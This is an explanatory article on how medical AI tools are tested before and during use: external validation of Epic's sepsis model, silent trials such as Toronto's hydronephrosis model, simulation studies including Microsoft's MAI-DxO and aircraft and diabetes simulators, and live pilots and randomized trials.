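In October 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The second version came out the next month. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 stays, and the new one did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and its alerts were right 13% to 26% of the time, compared with 7% to 14%.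 As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

The old version scored 0.84, slightly above the range Epic had advertised. If the first independent test had used that site and that definition of sepsis, the model might have passed.

The new version also has a weakness, which matters more at hospitals with slower laboratories. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would cut the new version's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

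### How far radiology algorithms fall

Algorithms that read medical images might perform better on outside data than sepsis alerts, which depend heavily on how staff behave. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 algorithms that researchers had tested both on their own data and on someone else's.

| Change on outside data | Algorithms |
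|---|---|
| Any drop | 70 of 86 (81%) |
| Drop of at least 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale | 42 of 86 (49%) |
| Drop of at least 0.10 | 21 of 86 (24%) |

If new sites made no difference, about half the algorithms would score lower by chance, so the 81% that did is clear evidence of a real drop. The size of the drop is less certain, because the outside datasets were mostly smaller, which makes individual results noisy, and researchers may not publish their worst results. Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with a larger drop, so a buyer can't tell from the design of the original study which algorithms will perform as well elsewhere.

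*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a successor review, reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. It covers only six studies and its tables contain small errors, so it is weak evidence that newer algorithms generalize better. Its most useful finding is that a neck-fracture detector kept its sensitivity on older trauma patients (85% before, 86% after), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. If one patient in ten had a fracture, the share of alerts that were correct would fall from 61% to 24%. The detector study had only 100 patients, half of them with fractures.

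More recent reviews of particular diseases report mixed results. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) covers models that predict from scans whether treatment before surgery has cleared a tumour. It found that between 2019 and 2026, AUCs rose gradually on developers' own data and fell gradually on outside data, but there were few outside results, so the trend may be noise. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026), a brain-scan model scored 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu. Another model, which used handwriting and movement, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training.

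### One certificate or many local tests

Researchers disagree about what follows for a hospital that wants to use a model which has already passed elsewhere.

The reasons for relying on tests at several other sites are largely practical. The rule of thumb is that validation needs 100 to 200 cases of the condition. If 3.3% of a hospital's stays involve sepsis, it needs about 3,000 to 6,000 stays to validate a sepsis model, which a large hospital can collect quickly. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, it needs 100,000 to 200,000 patients. A small hospital would take years to collect that many, and by then its patients and treatments would have changed. Someone also has to determine which patients had the condition. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without any local validation. Requiring every hospital to do its own would be hardest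 for the hospitals with the fewest statisticians.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that, instead of relying on external validation, each hospital test a model on its own patients before switching it on, then retest and retune it at intervals, as software companies routinely do. They say many models use information about how a hospital runs as well as about the patient's body, and there is no reason for the information about the hospital to carry over elsewhere. They would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They don't estimate what the local testing would cost.

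Retuning also makes it harder to combine evidence across hospitals, because each one ends up testing a slightly different model. Wong and colleagues could not say how the new Epic model performs without tuning, because all four of their sites had tuned it. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version and got an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned versions. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so their results don't establish how much tuning helps. A hospital that retrains the model on its own recent records also risks training it on outcomes that the model itself caused, as in the radiotherapy example.

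Tests at many sites are still useful because they show how much performance varies. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers checked in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for calibration was so wide that a new hospital could expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many. Intervals this wide give a hospital good reason to test locally, whereas narrow ones would justify a much lighter check. Buyers often lack the data to know how much a product's performance varies. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) looked at 36 approved products that analyse eye images and found no published evidence for seven and a single validation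 study for another eight.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test in any case, since even good results at tens of sites would not guarantee good results at the next. The evidence supports them at least on thresholds and alert volume. The right threshold for the Epic model varied so much between health systems that a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss most cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. A hospital can count how many alerts a setting would produce without knowing any diagnoses, and even a small one can do this in a few weeks.

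### Nobody has acted on the advice

External validation still scores predictions against records, and usually no doctor saw the output. The software affected anyone's care in 11 of the 131 studies that Ong and colleagues found.

Unusually, staff saw the alerts during the four-system test of the new Epic model, because the hospitals depended on them. This made the accuracy figures harder to interpret. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis required both, so an alert could help produce a recorded case of sepsis that then counted as a correct prediction. Recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that this effect was small. But every site had switched from another alert, so there was no comparison group of patients without one. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

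## Silent mode: running on live cases with the output hidden

A silent run avoids the problem that visible alerts caused in the four-system test of the new Epic model. The advisor runs on current patients' cases at the hospital that plans to use it, but its output goes into a log that nobody treating those patients can read, so the output can't affect the outcomes that researchers later use to score the advisor.

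### Setting up a silent run

1. The team freezes the model, so that every case meets the same version, and connects it to the live data feed that it will use later.
2. The software logs each prediction with the time. In a test at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, which *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes, a model predicted on admission how long each patient would stay. The test covered 1,052 admissions over six months.
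3. A separate team looks after the log, so that the people making decisions stay blind to it.
4. Everyone waits for the outcomes, which takes days for a short hospital stay and years for some cancers.
5. The researchers compare predictions with outcomes, and count the cases that got a late prediction or none.
6. They set the alert threshold, then check it on later cases.

Some of the faults that appear at the first step would never show up in a retrospective test, because it uses data that has already been collected. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads mammograms in Aberdeen. Images from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the software, because an old coding error ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. At a hospital in Taiwan, a hardware failure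 stopped a rib-fracture detector from working in real time for 14 days of a three-month test. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* leaves those days out of its turnaround times. That is reasonable for measuring normal speed, but a hospital that relied on the detector would have had no timely advice for about 15% of the period.

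Live data also rule out ordinary data leakage, since a model can't use a diagnosis code that staff haven't entered yet. *DEPLOYR*, which describes Stanford's system for running models inside medical records, adds that silent runs can expose a badly chosen test set. Developers sometimes exclude patients from the test set using facts that emerge only after the time of prediction, but a live model has to score those patients too. However, the live feed still includes signs of what the doctor already suspects, such as an order for a lactate test.

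### The kidney model that flagged everyone

The most instructive published case is *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attempt at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to predict from early ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It goes away in many infants, but others have an obstruction that needs an operation. Doctors usually follow these infants with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have tests that involve radiation and a catheter.

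One model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out scans. From August to December 2020, its developers ran it on new patients while a separate research team recorded its predictions, and the AUC was 0.50.

| Test scans | What the team had changed | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the original set | Nothing | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
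| First silent trial | Added age and side of the kidney | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Also re-saved the images as JPEG files | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | Also retrained on both earlier sets | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

A sensitivity of 100% with a specificity of 0% means that the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The image files had also changed from JPEG to PNG. The results suggest that the file change was almost entirely responsible, although Kwong and colleagues present all three as problems they corrected. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC by 0.01. Running the new images through the original cropping and processing steps hadn't helped either.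 The AUC jumped to 0.85 only when the team saved the processed images as JPEGs and reloaded them, and a version without age or side then reached 0.84.

An external validation could easily have missed this fault, because a researcher preparing old scans for the test might have routinely converted them to JPEG.

The second silent trial is better evidence that the repair worked. The team had used the first trial's scans to find the fault, so the 0.85 is not an independent result. The second trial used 711 new kidney scans, and the AUC held up. At the chosen threshold, the model would have flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and 293 of the 636 others, so about one flag in five would have been correct. That may be acceptable for deciding which patients to watch closely, but not which to operate on.

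These numbers are also less certain than they look. The 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children, and Kwong and colleagues treated repeat scans of the same child as independent. They report 100% sensitivity for girls, but this rests on six scans. Even if those six were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%, using the exact bound for small samples. Scans were also labelled "obstructed" based on whether a surgeon operated, and that decision depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

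### Setting the threshold

A silent run can reveal a badly set threshold even when the model ranks patients as well as before. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 women's scans, typically within 18 minutes of screening, while the first human reading took two days. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on old scans. But at the thresholds the team had chosen using scans from around 2016, the software would have recalled far more women for further tests than the first human reader did.

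| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the adjustment, the software just met that target at the first service but was still well above it at the second. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason. In the team's tests on old scans, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

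Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold after about two weeks, based mainly on recall rates. Measuring accuracy takes much longer, because researchers must wait to learn which women had cancer. The 0.98 covers only cancers that doctors found within about three months of the screening. In the team's study of 115,973 older scans, the software caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found at the time, but only 54% once the researchers added those found over the next 39 months. The first human readers caught 44% on that longer count. A short silent run therefore overstates the share of cancers the software catches. It also counts a correct early warning as a false alarm if the readers missed the same cancer.

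The right threshold depends on accuracy and on how much work the staff can take on. *Accelerating health system innovation*, which describes practice at Duke University's health system, lists alerts per shift and the time needed to assess each one among the measures teams there use. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes another breast-screening project, in which the software flagged about 11% of cases for an extra review during two pilots. The team made the threshold stricter before routine use to suit the site's workload, and the share fell to 7.4%.

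In *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), the Royal College of Radiologists advises UK departments to check a sample of the silent alerts for each abnormality and estimate how many are false. Manufacturers don't normally supply this figure, because it varies with prevalence. The College also suggests using good and bad examples from the silent run to train staff.

### When the silent system sees something the staff missed

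A silent system will eventually flag a danger that the staff have overlooked. For example, the log may point to a likely cancer in a woman whom two radiologists have just cleared, and a researcher who reads it will have information her doctors lack. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar problem in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*. Researchers who passively collect large amounts of data on participants have to decide what duty they have to watch for harm and step in.

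The main argument for keeping the output hidden is that nobody yet knows whether the alerts are informative. In the first Toronto trial, anyone passing on the model's warnings would have told every family to expect surgery. Even informative alerts may seldom help. With the first Epic model, staff at Michigan would have had to check about 38 flagged stays promptly to find one patient who might have benefited, and the hospital would then have been testing a new form of care.

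Hiding the output is harder to justify when a check is quick and the disease progresses slowly. De Vries and colleagues hid the software's output until the radiologists had made their final decision on each woman. If they had decided not to recall her but the software had flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked at it again with the suspicious areas marked. These readers reviewed 1,345 scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. They found only one cancer for every 122 reviews, but 63% of the reviews took no more than half a minute. Because the radiologists had made their decisions before the output was revealed, the researchers still knew what would have happened without the software.

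This arrangement favours the software. The extra reviews uncover cancers that the software caught and the readers missed, but none that both missed. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the true sensitivity of either the software or the readers until they have three years of follow-up.

Other protocols remove patients' names but keep a way to restore them. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran software on anonymised chest scans that radiologists at an English hospital trust had already reported on. One scientist kept the key linking scans to patients. Two senior radiologists checked each finding that the software had flagged as missing from the report, and a third settled disagreements. If the reviewers confirmed a significant finding, the scientist could identify the patient and the trust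 would notify the clinical team. They confirmed 63 of 330 flags. The test used past scans, but the same procedure would suit a silent run where a delay of a few days does no harm.

It would not suit sepsis, where a warning is useful for only a few hours. A sepsis team could seal the log until the outcomes are in, so that nobody knowingly withholds a warning. Or it could have a clinician check only the highest scores and leave those patients out of the main analysis, although the analysis would then lose some of the most informative cases. Either choice is defensible if the team makes it before the run begins and an ethics committee agrees.

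### Uneven practice and the case for a rule

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent evaluation. The studies differed widely in what they called the method, why they used it and what they reported. The great majority gave technical scores such as AUC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also included relatively little about how people would use the output or about the views of staff and patients.

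Ethical oversight of these studies also varies. The Aberdeen team's hospital classed the team's study as a service evaluation that needed no ethical approval. A research ethics committee reviewed the London study, and women could opt out. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies in the United States usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must formally decide whether the software is a medical device.

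The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group, wants to set common standards. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the group in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argued that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the group plans to develop guidance through an international consensus process. The group prefers the name "translational trial" for a broader test that would also cover staff behaviour, cost, law, ethics and environmental effects. The Toronto team had already done a little of this. It found that a new user could get a prediction in under a minute, and that 68% of the 44 families it surveyed supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace contact with the doctor.

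Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and worked on the Toronto study, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI. She has called the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on her own experience at the Toronto hospital. Nobody knows what share of models fail at this stage, since a hospital that quietly drops a model has little reason to publish the result.

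A limited requirement would still be easy to justify. Any hospital can check within weeks that the data arrive, that the model doesn't flag everyone and that staff could handle the number of alerts. These checks would have caught both the Toronto and London faults. A requirement to measure accuracy as well would be much harder to meet. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing software with human readers in a single subgroup takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, and their eight-week run produced 73 in total. Without agreed standards, a hospital could also satisfy that requirement by reporting an AUC from a few hundred unreliably labelled cases.

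### What a hidden output cannot show

Weather services also run new models alongside existing ones before relying on them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran its AI model, AIFS, experimentally beside its physics-based model before making it operational in February 2025. This was not a silent run, because the experimental forecasts were public, but publishing them hardly affects the test, since a forecast can't change the weather. Both models make predictions about the same storm, and within days forecasters can see which was closer.

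Medical predictions are harder to score, but the comparison still works if the outcome eventually becomes known. It doesn't work when an advisor recommends treatments, because the silent run records only how patients fared on the treatment the doctor chose. Researchers must still rely on the off-policy estimates that made the AI Clinician so hard to judge, though with newer data. The same problem arises with an AI agent whose second step depends on the result of its first.

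Even a perfect score in silent mode would not show how doctors would respond to the advice or whether acting on it would help. *DEPLOYR* argues that the ultimate test is how using a model affects a clinical or operational outcome.

The Aberdeen study's forecast of benefits depends on these unknowns. De Vries and colleagues used the hidden output to calculate what would happen if the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. Combined with the extra reviews, this would have cut the number of human readings by up to 31%. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read each scan as they do now. A first reader who knows no colleague will look at most of the scans might search more carefully or come to rely on the software, and a silent run can't show which.

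## Simulation: modelled patients, acted cases and artificial encounters

Unlike a silent run, a simulation can show what happens when someone follows the advice, because researchers can run the same case with and without the advisor and compare the outcomes. They can also repeat rare emergencies as often as they like without hurting anyone. The results are only as good as the simulation is realistic, and realism varies a lot among the three main kinds. Care-pathway models imitate a clinic or ward, with its queues and staff. In acted or scripted cases, people or an AI work through a case whose answer the researchers already know. Physical and physiological simulators use equations to compute how an aircraft moves or how a body handles a drug.

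### What alerts do to a ward

Discrete-event simulation is a common type of care-pathway model. A program generates patients who arrive at random times, wait for a nurse or a scanner, occupy a bed and leave. Modellers take arrival rates, treatment times and staffing from hospital records, published studies or clinicians' experience. They add the advisor as a step that flags patients at a given sensitivity and specificity. For diseases that progress slowly, modellers often use a state-transition model instead, in which patients move between conditions such as healthy, ill and dead with a set probability at each time step.

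A simple queue shows what such a model can add to an accuracy score. Suppose one nurse checks every sepsis alert on a ward and spends ten minutes on each, on average, so the nurse can handle μ = 6 alerts an hour. If alerts arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, the average wait in the simplest queueing model is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

| Alerts per hour | Average wait before the nurse starts |
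|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 110 minutes |

A hospital that lowered the alert threshold to catch more sepsis might go from four alerts an hour to five. Patients with alerts, including those with sepsis, would then wait half an hour longer on average, but the AUC would not change.

Few developers do this kind of work. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review in the journal *JMIR AI*, found 886 studies from 1994 to 2023 that proposed a clinical advisor. Only 21 studies met its criteria for simulating the care pathway around one. Nineteen of the 21 estimated effects on patients, ten estimated effects on how the service ran, such as waiting times or referral rates, and six looked at costs. None measured effects on clinicians, such as overload or burnout, even though more alerts mean more work for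 them. Studies published since the review's search ended may have filled some of that gap.

Five of the 21 did include assumptions about clinicians. For example, Wornow and colleagues' 2023 simulation of a clinic that screens for narrowed leg arteries included the clinic's limited capacity and the chance that a doctor sees an alert and follows it. A hospital can vary such numbers to find out how much of an advisor's benefit would remain if doctors ignored half the alerts, but it can't learn from the model how many they will ignore.

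Eight of the studies also used the simulation to tune the advisor itself, for instance by searching for the sepsis threshold with the lowest total cost. This can produce a better threshold than tuning for accuracy alone. But the advisor may then be fitted to mistakes in the simulated clinic, just as a model can overfit its training records, so a good result in the same simulation is no longer independent evidence.

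### Scripted cases and Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medical schools have long tested students on actors who play patients from a script. Sivaraman and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea when they gave physicians written sepsis cases. Microsoft's researchers have since used a language model in place of the actor.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The journal chooses these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. Each test has a price, so ordering everything is expensive. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically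 asked for it. Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The gatekeeper also makes up plausible results when someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, but that hinted that the person was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. By the rule of three, the true rate of leaks could still be as high as about 0.6% per answer. Doctors made about 14 requests per case, so up to about 8% of cases could contain a leak. Leaks could help both the doctors and the AI, so they cast more doubt on each side's score than on the gap between the two.

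The judge seems to have been fair. When Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', they disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

The system under test, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors: one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, and the other two watch the cost and check for errors. *Science* published the full study in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

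The gap between MAI-DxO and physicians depends partly on whether the physicians could look things up. In the 2025 version they could not, because they might have found the published case online, and they averaged 20%. In the *Science* study, physicians scored 22% without references and 14 points higher with them. The physicians in the 2025 version were also all generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. MAI-DxO still did far better than physicians with or without references. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because in the 2025 version it did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal had published after the models' training data ended.

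The format's omissions matter more for a hospital. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that always suspects something rare would do well on these cases but might send hundreds of people with ordinary headaches for scans. The emergency cases are closer to everyday practice, and the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians on them was 33 points instead of 47. But on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues say those cases resemble discharge summaries, which staff write after most of the diagnostic work is done.

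The simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about it, the patient admitted it, and the diagnosis cost $795. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Asking was clearly the better strategy, but a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitizer. The gatekeeper answers truthfully from the file and in clinical language, whereas people in the chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues often left out facts that the chatbot needed.

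No one acted on MAI-DxO's diagnoses, either. The system was compared with doctors and did not advise them, so its score doesn't show how often a doctor would accept a correct suggestion or reject a wrong one. The simulation also left out treatment, discomfort and the wait for test results. Microsoft plans to test the system next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the researchers will study how well it triages patients in emergency waiting rooms. EconoTimes adds that real patients will interact with it while physicians assess them independently. Patients, who forget things and get them wrong, would then replace the gatekeeper.

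### Aircraft encounters built from radar

Aviation regulators have relied on simulation for much longer. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which follows fixed rules to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, gives the same kind of advice but looks it up in a table that engineers computed in advance by optimising over a statistical model of how aircraft move.

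The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires rigorous safety studies before such a system enters service. Flight tests alone can't supply the evidence because they cover only a few situations, as *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) explains. Engineers therefore generate artificial encounters:

1. They collect radar tracks. For one US model, MIT Lincoln Laboratory used more than 120 sensors over nine months.
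2. They estimate from the tracks how often aircraft meet at various speeds, heights and angles, and how they turn and climb from moment to moment.
3. They draw random encounters from these statistics.
4. They simulate each encounter with and without the advisor, and count the near mid-air collisions.

The main result is the risk ratio:

near-collisions with the advisor / near-collisions without it

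A ratio of 0.1 means the advisor prevents nine in ten. Engineers ran 500,000 encounters to check the latest version of TCAS II. European engineers built an encounter model for newer systems, including members of the ACAS X family, from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. They also replayed real close encounters to see whether ACAS X would give advice that pilots and controllers could accept. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that, in simulations, ACAS X was 10 to 20 times better than TCAS II at avoiding a near-collision once two aircraft had lost their normal separation.

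The FAA flew a prototype in 2013, and US and European standards bodies published the technical standard for the airliner version in 2018. The test flights could confirm that the equipment worked in the air and that real encounters went roughly as the simulator predicted, but there were far too few flights to measure the collision rate.

### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it in doses. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can make someone unconscious within hours, so a faulty dosing algorithm is dangerous to test on people.

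Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built a simulator that tracks glucose through the body minute by minute. In simplified form:

change in blood glucose = glucose from meals + glucose from the liver − glucose used by tissues − glucose lost in urine

Further equations describe how injected insulin reaches the blood and changes the second and third of these quantities. Each virtual patient is a different set of values for the constants in the equations, such as how strongly the body responds to insulin. The researchers created 300 of them (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), so that an algorithm would have to work for a wide range of bodies.

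In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms, but not for tests on people. A developer whose algorithm did well on the virtual patients could ask to start small, closely supervised human studies, and larger ones came later. The simulator made the first human tests safer and quicker to reach. The evidence that patients benefited came from a six-month randomized trial of 168 people, published in 2019. An automated system that grew out of this research raised the share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the share stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

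### When to believe a simulator

Regulators had the same two reasons to trust the aircraft and diabetes simulators. Researchers had checked each one against real-world measurements, and what they simulate obeys known laws. An aircraft can't change direction instantly, and the glucose from a meal has to go somewhere. Such laws limit what can happen even in situations nobody has recorded, so each simulator can be useful a little beyond its data.

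To assess a simulator's credibility, engineers first verify that the program solves its equations correctly. They then validate it by comparing its output with real measurements, preferably ones that the builders did not use to set its constants. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary the uncertain assumptions to see which ones change the conclusion. They must also check that the validation covers the intended use, since a simulator that matches blood glucose after meals may predict it poorly during a day of hard exercise.

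Under a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for medical devices, how much checking a model needs depends on how heavily the decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The diabetes simulator had considerable influence on whether a human study could start, but doctors would still be watching the first patients. The simulator would have needed much stronger support if the FDA had used it to approve a product for home use without a trial.

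For care-pathway models, *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* recommends comparing the simulation with past health records, asking clinicians whether it behaves like their ward, and varying its assumptions. The review did not grade how well the 21 studies did any of this.

Running more simulated cases reduces random error, but not the error caused by wrong assumptions in the model. If 1,000 of 500,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision, the random error in that count is about 6% either way, and simulating a hundred times as many encounters would reduce it to 0.6%.

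### The trouble with simulated people

In aviation simulations, the most doubtful assumption is about how pilots respond. When simulations allowed for variation in pilots' responses, that variation affected the results more than anything else. Human pilots controlling simulated drones followed 94% of the first instructions to turn, but fewer than half by the fourth update to an instruction.

Suppose an advisor prevents a share e of near-collisions when pilots follow it and none when they don't. If pilots follow it a share c of the time, the share of near-collisions that remains is 1 − c × e.

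| | Old advisor (e = 95%) | New advisor (e = 99%) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots always comply | 5% remain | 1% remain | 5 times |
| Pilots comply 94% of the time | 10.7% remain | 6.9% remain | 1.5 times |

The new advisor looks five times as good as the old one when pilots are perfect, but most of that advantage disappears when they comply 94% of the time, even though the aircraft and software are the same.

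Pilots are among the most predictable human users because they train for these alerts, have a short list of possible responses and must normally follow the advice. A doctor can ignore a sepsis alert, order another test or ask a colleague, and may respond quite differently to the fiftieth false alarm than to the first. A patient at home can misread the advice or never mention the main symptom. No equation describes this behaviour, and it changes with the advisor's wording and track record, so data from an older product may not apply to a new one.

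Language models can now simulate users cheaply and in large numbers, but these simulated users tend to be articulate and cooperative, and Bean and colleagues found that they did not match real ones. Validating them requires data on how real people use the advisor, which the simulation was meant to replace. The same problem affects general-purpose AI. Efforts such as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation try to forecast how a model will behave once released, and much of that behaviour depends on what people ask it to do.

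Payment systems fall in between. A simulation such as the one in the Bank of Canada paper can reproduce the settlement rules exactly, because they are written down. But it still depends on assumptions about how other banks would respond if an AI agent began holding back payments to save cash. They might start holding back their own payments, for example.

Simulated users are still good for finding faults. If a chatbot misses an obvious emergency when a simulated patient describes chest pain in plain words, the developer has something to fix, whether or not real patients talk that way. Estimating how often the fault will occur in use is much harder. To help estimate this, a developer can put real people into the simulation, as the drone researchers did with pilots and Sivaraman and colleagues did with physicians. The participants' reactions are genuine, though they know no aircraft will crash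 and no patient will die.

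## Live pilots and randomized trials: what happens when people get the advice

In a live pilot, the advice can affect patients' care, which it could not in most of the tests described so far. A few clinicians use the advisor with real patients under close supervision. If the pilot goes well, a randomized trial can follow.

### What a small pilot can check

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship and usually works without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that sends visit notes to a large language model and returns its comments. The first version ran only when a clinician clicked a button.

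Penda's quality team then reviewed 100 random cases, comparing the notes before and after the advice, and could judge 99 of them. On a five-point scale, the team gave 64 of the model's answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a neutral 3, and found none harmful. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3%. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day and clinicians used the tool in about 60% of them, so a 3% rate would mean about 18 harmful answers a day.

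A pilot of this size can show much more about how people use the tool. Clinicians often ignored comments that were correct and useful, so Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Live testing then exposed faults that no accuracy score would have revealed. Advice that arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Closing one red alert made the software check the half-written notes again, which could set off another. The model also raised red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda made the threshold more lenient.

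A larger trial can include a pilot stage. When Penda's clinics later hosted a randomized trial of AI Consult, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or sites

Randomizing by patient gives the most information per case, but it risks contamination, in which the advisor also changes the comparison group's care. A doctor who sees an alert for one patient may learn to look for the same problem in the next patient, whose alert is switched off. The two groups then look more alike than they should.

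If a fraction c of the advisor's effect leaks into the comparison group, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − c) of the true one. The number of patients needed to detect it grows by about

1 / (1 − c)²

A leak of 30% therefore doubles the necessary size of the trial. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) expected some contamination in their trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, so they enrolled 20% more patients than they otherwise needed. By this formula, the extra patients make up for a leak of about 9%. The researchers acknowledge that a bigger sample does not correct the bias, so the measured effect will still be too small.

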